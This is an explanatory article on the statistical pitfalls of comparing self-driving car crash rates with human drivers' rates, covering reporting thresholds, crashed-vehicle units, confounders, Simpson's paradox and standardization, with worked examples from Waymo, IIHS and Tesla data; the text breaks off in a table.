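# Comparing the Safety Records of Automated Systems and Humans When the Groups Differ

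## How crash rates of automated and human drivers are compared

Self-driving cars carry paying passengers in a growing number of American cities. Regulators, insurers and the companies that run these fleets judge the cars' safety largely by comparing their crash rate with that of human drivers. A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the amount of driving, usually measured in miles. The comparison divides the automated rate by the human rate, and the public usually sees the result as a percentage, such as "68% fewer crashes than human drivers".

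The crash rates of automated and human drivers are hard to compare because they come from different record-keepers and often cover different roads and times of day. Companies and motorists also have different reasons to report minor crashes, so two groups that drive equally well can have very different crash rates.

### Driver assistance and automated driving systems

SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, uses the same scale. Under the definitions in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once, but the human must stay fully engaged in the driving. General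 Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, and "driver assistance" in crash comparisons generally means this level. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some circumstances while a person stays ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving within certain limits, without anyone ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by auto insurers, reports in the news release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.

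NHTSA uses the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 through 5. In studies that compare the crash rates of robotaxi fleets with those of human drivers, the robotaxis are Level 4, so the term there means a system that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. The crash record of a driver assistance system reflects both the system and the person supervising it. Even a Level 4 car may have a test driver aboard, so researchers separate out driverless operation, in which no human driver is in the vehicle.

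Those "set conditions" make up the system's operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), which is the places, roads and conditions in which it may drive. Through 2024, the driverless cars of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, stayed off freeways, and in the San Francisco region they kept roughly to San Francisco County. Human drivers are not limited in this way, and in the regions where Waymo operated, 22% of their police-recorded crash involvements happened on interstates and freeways. Unless the human data are limited to the system's operating domain, the comparison will cover driving in different places and conditions.

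### Four counts from four sources

Waymo's notes on its safety data describe a crash-rate comparison in terms of four counts: crashes and miles driven for the automated system, and crashes and miles driven for humans. Each count comes from a separate source.

Data on crashes involving automated systems come from company reports. NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times, most recently effective June 16, 2025. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order named 106 companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency collects these reports to find safety defects early, so that it can investigate and, if necessary, force a recall. It calls the order an "early-warning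 mechanism" and says that it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The current version runs for three years from April 2025, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and mileage data for automated vehicles are scarce. Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA therefore warns on its public data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that its crash counts are not adjusted for exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have happened. A company with more reported crashes than its rival may simply drive many more miles. When commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage, it declined because doing so would change the focus of the order and add to the companies' burden. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but other operators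 publish little or nothing, so research on automated crash rates is largely about Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and can include every company but cannot show who crashes more often.

Crash counts for human drivers come from police reports that the states compile. Mileage comes from Federal Highway Administration estimates, which are broken down by urbanized area and class of road. These estimates may be unreliable. In Phoenix, the estimate for roads other than interstates and freeways fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of drivers in police-reported crashes barely changed. The human crash rate therefore rose from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but found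 that it made no substantive difference to their overall result.

### A worked example

The 68% figure comes from that study, which IIHS published in July 2026. Teoh and his coauthors began with 1,692 reports filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description. The researchers read each description and kept the 159 crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, because their data on human drivers came from police reports. Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159 crashes, including 64 in driverless operation.

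| | Vehicles in crashes | Miles driven | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, same regions | 900,509 | 222 billion | 4.06 |

The rate ratio is the automated rate divided by the human rate, or 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.32. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates, so 0.32 means the automated rate was 68% lower. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashed vehicles instead of 64. Teoh and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which accounts for chance variation in a count as small as 64 but not for differences in the conditions under which the two groups drove.

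Both rows of the table count vehicles in crashes, which are easily confused with crashes. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. The crash rate is 0.5 per 100 miles, because there was one crash in 200 miles, but the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles, because each car had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records only its own cars' miles and crashes, so its figure is always a crashed-vehicle rate. Official summaries often give the crash rate instead. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about 1.8 vehicles per crash. If the IIHS researchers had counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles for human drivers, and that national average had held in their cities, the ratio would have been about 0.57, and a 68% advantage would have looked like 43%.

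Crashes per mile are also a better basis for comparison than miles between crashes. Suppose one system averages 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another averages 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000. Both systems go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than humans do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than humans and the second has 50% fewer.

The IIHS figure covers 2021 to 2024, and Waymo's fleet has since driven several times as far. In September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human baseline (the human crash rate it uses for comparison). Teoh and colleagues had estimated an 81% reduction in injury crashes for the earlier period. The similar results are somewhat reassuring because the two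 analyses build the human baseline differently, but both use Waymo's own count of its miles.

### Three meanings of "safer than humans"

A rate ratio of 0.32 seems to show that the machine is the safer driver. "Safer driver" can mean at least three things, and each claim needs a different comparison group.

The historical question is whether this fleet crashed less per mile than the people who drove in the same places in the same years. The right comparison group is all of those people, including those who were drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo calls this the "status quo" question, and the IIHS calculation addresses it. Waymo's fleet did crash far less per mile in those years, provided that the four counts are comparable.

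A second claim is that the system drives more skillfully than a person would on the same trips, at the same hours, in a comparable car. Testing this requires a matched group of drivers, and someone has to decide which drivers to use. Teoh and colleagues distinguish how humans actually drive from how well a human could drive, and regard both as legitimate baselines. If drunk, tired and reckless drivers cause a large share of human crashes, a fleet could have a much lower crash rate than the average driver but a higher one than a careful driver. Waymo has tested its software's collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive, and no one stays that way for a whole year of driving. Professional drivers would be another option, but Waymo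 knows of no public source that counts both crashes and miles for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

The third claim, about policy, is that replacing human driving with automated driving would reduce harm. Testing it requires comparing two whole traffic systems, one with robotaxis and one without, and only the first exists. The result depends on how many passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit by adding traffic. As a rough guide, at the worked example's ratio of 0.32, automated cars would have to drive a little more than three miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of crashed vehicles rose, leaving aside any effect of congestion on other road users. This suggests that a modest increase in traffic would not cancel a gain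 of this size. At a ratio of 0.8, the threshold would be only 1.25 miles for each mile replaced.

Public statements can easily turn a comparison of past crash rates into a claim about injuries prevented. Waymo says that at least 841 people avoided injuries because of its cars. That figure is the number of injury crashes expected over Waymo's miles at the human baseline rate, minus the number that occurred, assuming at least one injured person per crash. It is a reasonable way to express an 82% reduction in the past record. But it is a count of people spared injury only if average local drivers would otherwise have driven those same miles, including the ones the robotaxis drove empty.

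### Confounders, and which way they push

A confounder is something other than driving quality that affects crash risk and that one group meets more often than the other. Suppose two groups of equally good drivers both have 2 crashes per million miles by day and 6 by night. If one group does half its driving at night and the other a tenth, their overall rates are 4.0 and 2.4, and the first group looks 67% worse. Either group could be the automated one, so an unequal comparison does not by itself show that the result is too favorable to the automated system.

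Empty vehicles lower the injury rate in automated crashes. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS calculation had nobody aboard. Jang measured the effect in driverless crashes from several companies, using only crashes above a fixed level of severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the automated crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the automated vehicles had people inside, someone was injured in 44% of crashes, so occupancy accounted for about 42% of the gap. This correction is imperfect because occupied trips may also follow different routes at different hours. Whether to correct for occupancy depends on the claim. Empty vehicles distort a comparison of driving skill, but for the policy claim they are partly a real benefit, since a car with no one in it cannot injure its occupants.

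Towing inflates the count of serious crashes for automated vehicles, because fleet operators tow a robotaxi that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage, and researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. When every tow counted as serious, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, the automated sample contained no backing crashes. This is strictly a measurement problem, since towing affects which crashes are counted and not the risk of crashing, but it distorts the comparison much as a factor that affected the risk would.

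Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such trouble is to be expected whenever people use monitoring data from a deployed AI system to rank it against something else. They name four kinds of mismatch: in what the data measure, in exposure, in operating conditions, and in how events get into the record. For crash rates, the places to look are these:

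- The events counted. Companies have had to report very minor contacts, while American drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.
- The miles. Waymo's San Francisco cars stayed mostly in the city, and the IIHS baseline for them takes in Oakland and the surrounding area.
- The people in the baseline, who may be all local drivers or some more careful subset.
- The automated fleets. A result for Waymo does not carry over to another company, or necessarily to Waymo's next city.
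- The crash types added together, since a total gives a dented door the same weight as a head-on collision.
- The size of the sample. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, on the strength of two crashes.

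## Which crashes get counted

Crash databases contain only reported crashes, and robotaxi companies report a far larger share of their crashes than private drivers do. The reporting fraction is the share of crashes of a given kind that enter a database. If the two groups have different reporting fractions, the ratio of their recorded crash rates will differ from the ratio of their true crash rates. Collecting data over more miles does not correct this, because the new crashes are reported just as unequally.

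### How unequal reporting changes the ratio

Call the fleet's true crash rate A and the human one H. If a fraction *a* of the automated crashes and a fraction *h* of the human crashes reach the databases, the recorded rates are *a* × A and *h* × H. Dividing the first by the second gives:

observed ratio = true ratio × (automated reporting fraction ÷ human reporting fraction)

Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles and an automated fleet has 5, so the true ratio is 0.5. The company reports all 5. The human drivers report 40% of theirs, so the police know of 4. The observed ratio is 5 / 4 = 1.25, and a fleet that crashes half as often as people appears to crash 25% more often. At these reporting rates, a fleet looks safer than people only if its true ratio is below 0.4.

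Researchers can also make the automated fleet look too safe if they exclude minor crashes that human drivers would have reported to the police. Reporting rates vary with severity and from state to state, so a single correction factor is at best an average.

### What companies and drivers have to report

The first two versions of the Standing General Order required companies to report any physical impact that caused, or allegedly caused, any property damage. California had applied a similar rule to test vehicles since 2014. Teoh and colleagues found federal reports of a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot and of a parking gate's arm striking a car. The amendment that took effect in June 2025 added minimum amounts of property damage, similar to those in police reporting rules. A count of automated crashes spanning that change could therefore fall even if the driving stayed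 the same.

Human drivers' crashes have always had to meet a higher threshold to be counted. Arizona's is $300 of property damage, and California's and Texas's are $1,000. Pennsylvania requires that a vehicle be damaged enough to need a tow, according to *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, a study by Waymo researchers (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). Where the threshold is a dollar amount, the officer at the scene often has to guess the cost of repairs.

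Many drivers don't report even the crashes that exceed the threshold. One reason, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), is to avoid higher insurance premiums after a fender-bender. This motive doesn't apply to robotaxis, and their sensors register contacts that a person might not notice.

The standard estimate of the gap comes from Blincoe and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, a study for NHTSA. They combined police data, insurance claims and a national telephone survey, and estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with nonfatal injuries never enter police records, so the human reporting fractions are about 0.40 and 0.68. The 60% includes both crashes that drivers should have reported and crashes too small to require a report. The 2025 amendment raised the threshold for companies,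 which addressed some of the crashes too small to require a report but not those that drivers should have reported.

### Scaling the human count up

One remedy is to estimate the missing human crashes and add them to the count. With Blincoe's fractions, each police-reported crash with only property damage represents 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 crashes, and each police-reported injury crash represents 1 / 0.68 = 1.47. Researchers usually assume that the police know of every fatal crash, so they don't adjust that count.

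*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's first 7.14 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 8.8 crashes of any severity per million miles. The human rate in the same places was 4.68 in police records and 9.67 after scaling to account for unreported crashes. Waymo's rate was 0.91 times the scaled human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.20. Counting only police-reported crashes for both groups lowered the ratio to 0.45.

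The scaled figure depends heavily on the assumed reporting fraction. Blanco and colleagues (2016) used data from cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars to estimate that 84% of property-damage crashes go unreported, compared with Blincoe's estimate of 60%. That raises the multiplier from 2.5 to 6.25. Scanlon and colleagues calculated a national human rate of 9.4 crashed vehicles per million miles using Blincoe's estimate and 21.0 using Blanco's.

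The estimates for San Francisco differ even more. Blincoe's fractions give a human rate of 10.5. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found a rate of 15.5 for human ride-hailing drivers, using reports to a state regulator whose reporting threshold is unclear. Flannagan and colleagues (2023) recorded 64.9 in a fleet of mostly ride-hailing cars fitted with sensors. Waymo's ratio in the city was 1.57 against the lowest human rate and 0.30 against the highest. The highest rate is probably too high for this comparison because it may include curb strikes that did no damage, which Waymo would not have had to report.

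The lowest human rate, San Francisco's, is probably too low. California requires local police to pass on reports of injury crashes but not of crashes with property damage alone, and some agencies send few or no reports of property-damage crashes. These make up 71% of police-reported crashes nationally and 72% in Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, but only 33% in San Francisco. Multiplying by a national factor does not make up for reports that never reached the state database. If San Francisco had the national mix, its scaled human rate would be about 30 and Waymo's ratio would be roughly 0.55. These two figures are only illustrative, since a dense city with many pedestrians may really have a larger share of injury crashes. Kusano and colleagues regard the evidence on crashes of any severity as inconclusive, which seems right.

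A more serious problem with scaling is that it assumes the crashes people leave unreported resemble the minor ones that companies had to report. In about half of Waymo's crashes, both vehicles changed speed by less than 1 mph. Few people would remember such light contact in a telephone survey, so the scaled human count probably omits most of these crashes. Removing them from Waymo's count lowers the ratio from 0.91 to 0.46. This result is better treated as a sensitivity test than as a second estimate, because nobody could remove the same kind of crash from the human count.

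### Filtering the automated count down

The opposite remedy is to leave the police data unchanged and discard automated crashes that would not have entered it. Teoh and colleagues did this by cutting 736 crashes to the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They assessed each crash as if the car had no expensive sensors and did not carry a well-known company's name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any cases still in dispute. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, together 22% of the total.

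The filter greatly affects the result. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes, and the table compares three ways of counting them with the human rate of 4.06.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate per million miles | Ratio to human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported | 372 | 7.45 | 1.83 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Without the filter, Waymo's cars would appear to crash 83% more often than people. IIHS used the middle row, the more cautious of the two filtered counts. The finding would reverse only if reasonable people would report more than about 203 of the 372 crashes, or 55%, which is far above the 17% the researchers judged they would report.

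The researchers checked their judgments against notes of police involvement in the federal reports. The police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes", which suggests that the coding has some validity. The "no" group is so large that its 16% comes to about 92 crashes, and the police had some involvement in about 180 crashes overall, compared with the 159 that the researchers counted. This contradicts Teoh and colleagues' inference that they counted too many crashes, which they based on the absence of police from many that they had included. If Waymo's driverless count rose in proportion to the higher total, its ratio would be about 0.36 instead of 0.32. Even that may be too high, since an officer can attend without filing a report, and police may attend a driverless car's collision when they would ignore the same scrape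 between two private cars.

Jang provides a second check by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply a written version of the reasonable-person test. On the same kind of sample, the model labeled 26.8% of crashes "yes" or "maybe", compared with 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. An increase of that size would take Waymo's ratio to about 0.40. However, the model's label changed in about 18% of cases when Jang added or removed details that the model was instructed to ignore.

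Both methods also depend on descriptions that the companies wrote, some heavily redacted. Jang found 512 crashes where the report's data fields named a police agency, but the model labeled 240 of them "no", almost always because the description never mentioned the police. He therefore treats the reportable share as a lower bound. IIHS says that reading every description by hand cannot continue as the fleets grow.

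Using a single standard for all cities causes smaller errors, in different directions. Arizona's $300 threshold lets more small human crashes into the police data, so a standard closer to $1,000 would make Waymo look somewhat too good in Phoenix. California's missing property-damage reports would make Waymo look too bad in San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in the San Francisco region, and part of the difference between the two cities may come from record-keeping.

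Scaling up and filtering down give different answers here because they use different reporting fractions. Applying Blincoe's multipliers to the IIHS human data gives a rate of about 8.6. Waymo's 372 crashes then produce a ratio of about 0.87, close to the 0.91 that Kusano and colleagues found on earlier miles. The filtered ratio is 0.32. The gap may arise because even the scaled count misses minor contacts by human drivers, because Waymo's system avoids substantial crashes much better than trivial ones, or both. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without a good record of human drivers' contacts at parking-lot speeds. The filtered figure is the better guide to crashes that matter, because it leaves out the minor contacts, for which the human data are worst.

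### Counting only severe crashes

A third approach compares only outcomes that are hard to leave unreported, such as serious injuries or airbag deployments. Both sets of records identify airbag deployments directly, so researchers need neither a telephone survey nor a judgment about what a reasonable person would report. As crashes become more severe, the share of human crashes that are reported approaches 100%, so underreporting distorts the comparison less.

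Police records also miss some serious injuries. Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 27% of people with moderate injuries and 6% of those with serious ones do not appear in police data. San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records in 2017 and found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians. If the human baseline has the same gap, even a comparison of severe crashes makes human drivers look safer than they are. For crashes with any injury, Waymo's rate over its first 7.14 million miles was 0.22 times the police-recorded human rate and 0.15 times the human rate scaled up for unreported crashes. The correction matters less here than it does for minor crashes, but both ratios are based on three Waymo crashes.

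Counting only severe crashes discards most of the data. In 2023, Kusano and colleagues did not compare airbag deployments, serious injuries or deaths because Waymo had driven too few miles. The restriction also narrows the claim, because a fleet's record in severe crashes is weak evidence of how often it causes minor damage to other cars.

Tows are not a reliable sign of serious damage, because fleets also collect cars with little damage. Kusano and colleagues chose not to use tow-aways at all, since a broken sensor cover can be enough to require one. Jang found about five times as many tows of the automated vehicle alone as of the other vehicle. Damage does not easily explain this difference. The automated car is usually standing still when another vehicle hits it, so if damage determined which car was towed, the automated car should be towed less often than the other.

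Counting tows pushes the formula's automated reporting fraction above 1, because crashes that are not serious enter the data as serious. Jang's sample for 2021 to 2024 contained 243 serious automated crashes when any tow qualified, but 119 when only a tow of the other vehicle did. About half of the 243 counted as serious only because the fleet had towed its own car. These tows produced the apparent tenfold excess of backing crashes. Without them, the share of sideswipes between vehicles traveling in the same direction fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it. Ignoring tows of the automated car can
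 drop a crash that wrecked only the robotaxi and hurt nobody, but for most purposes that error is smaller than the one caused by counting them.

### Crashes, crashed vehicles and deaths

Two databases with identical reporting rules can still produce a false ratio if one counts crashes and the other counts vehicles in crashes. In an example from Scanlon and colleagues, the six cars in a town drive a combined 12,000 miles in a year. Two of them hit each other and a third runs off the road, so the town has one crash per 6,000 miles but one crashed vehicle per 4,000 miles.

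If a robotaxi that drove exactly as well as the townspeople joined them, its company would log one crash per 4,000 miles. Compared with the town's figure of one crash per 6,000 miles, the robotaxi would look 50% worse. At the 2021 national average of 1.78 vehicles per crash, the same mistake would nearly double the ratio, on top of any difference in reporting.

Fatality rates similarly depend on whether they count deaths or vehicles. In 2021, 42,939 people died on American roads, or 1.37 per 100 million miles. That year, 61,332 vehicles were in fatal crashes, or 1.96 per 100 million miles, which is 43% higher. A company that counts how often its cars are in fatal crashes needs to compare that count with the vehicle rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), an influential calculation of how many test miles it would take to prove a system safe, used the death rate.

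Young (2021), who reviewed six early comparisons, disagreed and held that the vehicle-level rate is the improper one. Scanlon and colleagues reply that he gave no mathematical reason, and the six-car town example supports them. A count of crashes is a sensible measure of how many collisions a city has to handle, but it is not a suitable baseline for one fleet's crash log.

The mistake is also common in the news. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had been in 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles, compared with roughly four for an average human on one measure and 1.6 on another. This made the fleet appear about four or eight times worse than people. TechSpot, writing about an earlier stage of the same record, gives the human rates behind these figures as one crash per 200,000 miles, which includes an allowance for unreported crashes, and one police-reported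 crash per 500,000 miles. The police-reported rate is almost exactly the nation's crashes divided by its miles, so it counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Allowing for 1.78 vehicles per crash would raise the expected four crashes to about seven and cut Tesla's multiple to about two. Even that comparison may favor Tesla, because its reports came under the amended federal order, while the allowance for unreported human crashes includes many that are too small for the order to cover.

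### The dispute over Waymo's fourfold crash rate

These errors are at the center of a dispute between Waymo's researchers and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University. In *Assessing Readiness of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024), Cummings compared crashes that companies reported in California in 2021 and 2022 with a national rate of police-reported crashes. She concluded that Waymo's cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers.

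Kusano and colleagues object that she compared crashes with any damage to crashes serious enough for a police report, did not adjust for unreported human crashes, and combined driverless miles with miles under a test driver. Scanlon and colleagues add that she counted crashes for humans but crashed vehicles for Waymo. They also note that she removed fatal crashes from the data but kept the miles from those trips, an error that hardly affects the total because fatal crashes are rare.

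Figures that Kusano and colleagues give for San Francisco show how much each choice matters. All rates are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Waymo | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | Police-reported, whole country | 16.5 | 4.10 | 4.0 |
| Any damage | Police-reported, San Francisco | 16.5 | 5.86 | 2.8 |
| Any damage | San Francisco, scaled up | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.57 |
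| Above 1 mph | San Francisco, scaled up | 8.0 | 10.5 | 0.76 |
| Police-reported | Police-reported, San Francisco | 1.7 | 5.86 | 0.29 |

The top row reproduces the fourfold figure. The bottom row uses the same standard on both sides, though it contains only three Waymo crashes.

Cummings's comparison also has points in its favor. It used public federal data, while the people who proposed the corrections work for Waymo. With only their correction for unreported crashes applied, Waymo's rate was still higher than that of San Francisco's drivers, though not by a statistically significant margin. She also did not single out Waymo. In later figures that Land Line, a magazine for truckers, published alongside her comments, Waymo had about 10 crashes per million miles, the best result among the robotaxi companies. Human ride-hailing drivers had nearly 14, and Cruise and Zoox, two rival robotaxi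 companies, had as many as 30 and 40. On those numbers, Waymo did better than human ride-hailing drivers but worse than the average motorist. The comparison with the average motorist is weaker, because that rate depends most on police reports.

Waymo's researchers are right that the fourfold figure compares two different kinds of event, but their own replacement figures for minor crashes are too uncertain to prove the opposite. The later IIHS study is better evidence against the fourfold claim because its researchers do not work for Waymo and they matched both the units and the kind of crash.

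In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (December 2025), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues blame the unit error on how easy it is to copy national totals from official summaries. They prefer that researchers download the underlying records and count the vehicles. The RAVE checklist, a guide for such studies that Waymo and IIHS researchers helped write, also covers the choice of units.

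### Where "9.1 against 4.1" comes from

Another comparison, still circulating in July 2026, put self-driving cars at 9.1 crashes per million miles and conventional cars at 4.1. It comes from Schoettle and Sivak's *A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles*, a University of Michigan report from October 2015.

The rate of 9.1 crashes per million miles comes from 11 crashes in 1.2 million miles between 2012 and September 2015. Google's test cars, with human operators aboard, drove 99% of those miles, mostly around Mountain View, California. In eight of the 11 crashes the self-driving car was stopped or moving at no more than 5 mph, and eight were rear-end collisions. Schoettle and Sivak found that the self-driving car was not at fault in any of the crashes. In two of them the operator was trying to take control just before the impact, and excluding those two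 would lower the rate to 7.5.

The figure of 4.1 crashes per million miles is a national estimate for 2013. Schoettle and Sivak started with 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and used an earlier version of Blincoe's fractions to add unreported ones, so people who quote the two rates as a raw comparison with police data are mistaken. They did not correct the units, however, and their human figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. At 1.78 vehicles per crash, it would be about 7.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, though unreported crashes may involve fewer vehicles on average. The ratio would then fall from 2.2 to about 1.25.

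Even before that correction, the data did not show which rate was higher. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 16.3 for self-driving cars and 3.5 to 4.7 for conventional vehicles. Schoettle and Sivak said the true rate for self-driving cars might be the lower one.

Less than three months later, a study that Google had commissioned from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute reversed the ranking. The study accounted for crash severity and unreported crashes. Insurance Journal's *Crash Rates Lower for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported its results as 3.2 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.2 for conventional ones. The institute cautioned that the self-driving rate was uncertain because it was based on only about 1.3 million miles. At 3.2 per million, that distance amounts to about four crashes. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd of IIHS counted only the Google crashes that met the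 police-reporting threshold and found a rate 64% below the human one. The same testing program thus appeared to crash at more than twice the human rate, then about a quarter below it, then almost two-thirds below it, largely because each group of researchers counted different crashes.

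## Where and when the miles are driven

Even when the same reporting rules apply to both groups, differences in the roads and hours they drive can distort the comparison and can even make the worse driver look better.

### How a worse driver can have a better record

Suppose human drivers have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 4 per million on city streets, and drive half their miles on each. An automated system has a crash rate 20% higher than theirs on each type of road, but drives 90% of its miles on highways.

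| | Highway rate | City rate | Highway share of miles | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Automated system | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.56 |

The ratio of the overall rates is 1.56 / 2.50 = 0.62, so the system looks 38% better than people although it is worse on every road. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen only if the roads differ in risk and the two groups drive different shares of their miles on each. Here the system looks better than people once highways make up more than 64% of its miles, a realistic share for a product like Tesla's driver assistance.

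The remedy is to work out what the human rate would have been on the system's own mix of roads. That is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. Against 1.3, the system's 1.56 gives a ratio of 1.2, which is the correct answer. The uncorrected or "crude" ratio is the product of two parts:

crude ratio = standardized ratio × mix factor

0.62 = 1.2 × 0.52

The mix factor is the human rate on the fleet's miles divided by the human rate on people's own miles, here 1.3 / 2.5. A factor below 1 means that the fleet drove on safer roads than people did, which makes the crude ratio too favorable to the fleet, and a factor above 1 means the opposite.

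The factor cannot fall below the human rate on the safest miles divided by the overall human rate, which is 0.4 in this example. For the mix of miles to explain all of the 0.32 that IIHS found for Waymo, the fleet would have had to drive only where people crash about a third as often as the regional average.

### Direct and indirect standardization

Standardization means recalculating a rate as if both groups had driven the same mix of miles. The researcher first divides the driving into strata, such as types of road, cities or hours of the day. In each stratum *s*, the fleet's crash rate is A*s*, the human crash rate is H*s*, and the fleet drives m*s* miles.

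In direct standardization, the researcher picks a standard mix of miles, with a share w*s* in each stratum, and applies it to both groups. The symbol Σ means the sum over all strata.

directly standardized ratio = Σ (w*s* × A*s*) ÷ Σ (w*s* × H*s*)

Indirect standardization compares the crashes the fleet actually had with the number that people would have had on the same miles:

indirectly standardized ratio = fleet's crashes ÷ Σ (m*s* × H*s*)

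The second formula gives the same answer as the first when the standard mix is the fleet's own, but it requires only the fleet's total number of crashes. Direct standardization requires a separate fleet rate for every stratum, and a rate based on two crashes is unreliable.

If the fleet is better or worse than people by the same proportion everywhere, the choice of standard mix makes no difference. In the example above, the ratio is 1.2 on both kinds of road, so it is 1.2 on any mixture of them. Real systems are rarely so uniform. A second invented system has half the human crash rate in cities (2 per million miles) and one and a half times the human rate on highways (1.5). It drives 90% of its miles on highways, and on that mix it has 1.55 crashes per million miles where people would have 1.3, a ratio of 1.19. On the human mix, which is half city and half highway, it would have 1.75 where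 people have 2.5, a ratio of 0.70. Both ratios are correct, but the first describes how the system did on the miles it drove, while the second estimates how it would do if it took over everyone's driving.

The choice of weights affects published figures too. Waymo reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes through June 2026. This figure combines city results, which range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, weighted by Waymo's own miles. San Francisco accounts for 30% of those miles, but about an eighth of the human miles in the 2024 estimates that IIHS used for its four regions. Los Angeles accounts for more than half of the human miles. Weighting Waymo's city rates by human miles, and leaving out Atlanta, which IIHS did not cover, lowers the reduction to about 75%. The calculation is rough because the city baselines already reflect where Waymo drives within each city.

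Two fleets' indirectly standardized ratios are not strictly comparable with each other, because each is weighted by a different set of miles.

### Reweighting the IIHS figures by city

The IIHS comparison pooled four urban regions. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles among these regions very differently, so Simpson's paradox can arise. Teoh and colleagues published crashes and miles for each region and year, so anyone can check whether it does. The table shows Waymo's driverless miles in each region multiplied by the human crash rate there.

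| Region | Waymo miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 4.63 | 130.7 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 2.40 | 38.4 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 4.01 | 20.7 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.48 | 1.9 |
| Total | 50.0 | | 191.8 |

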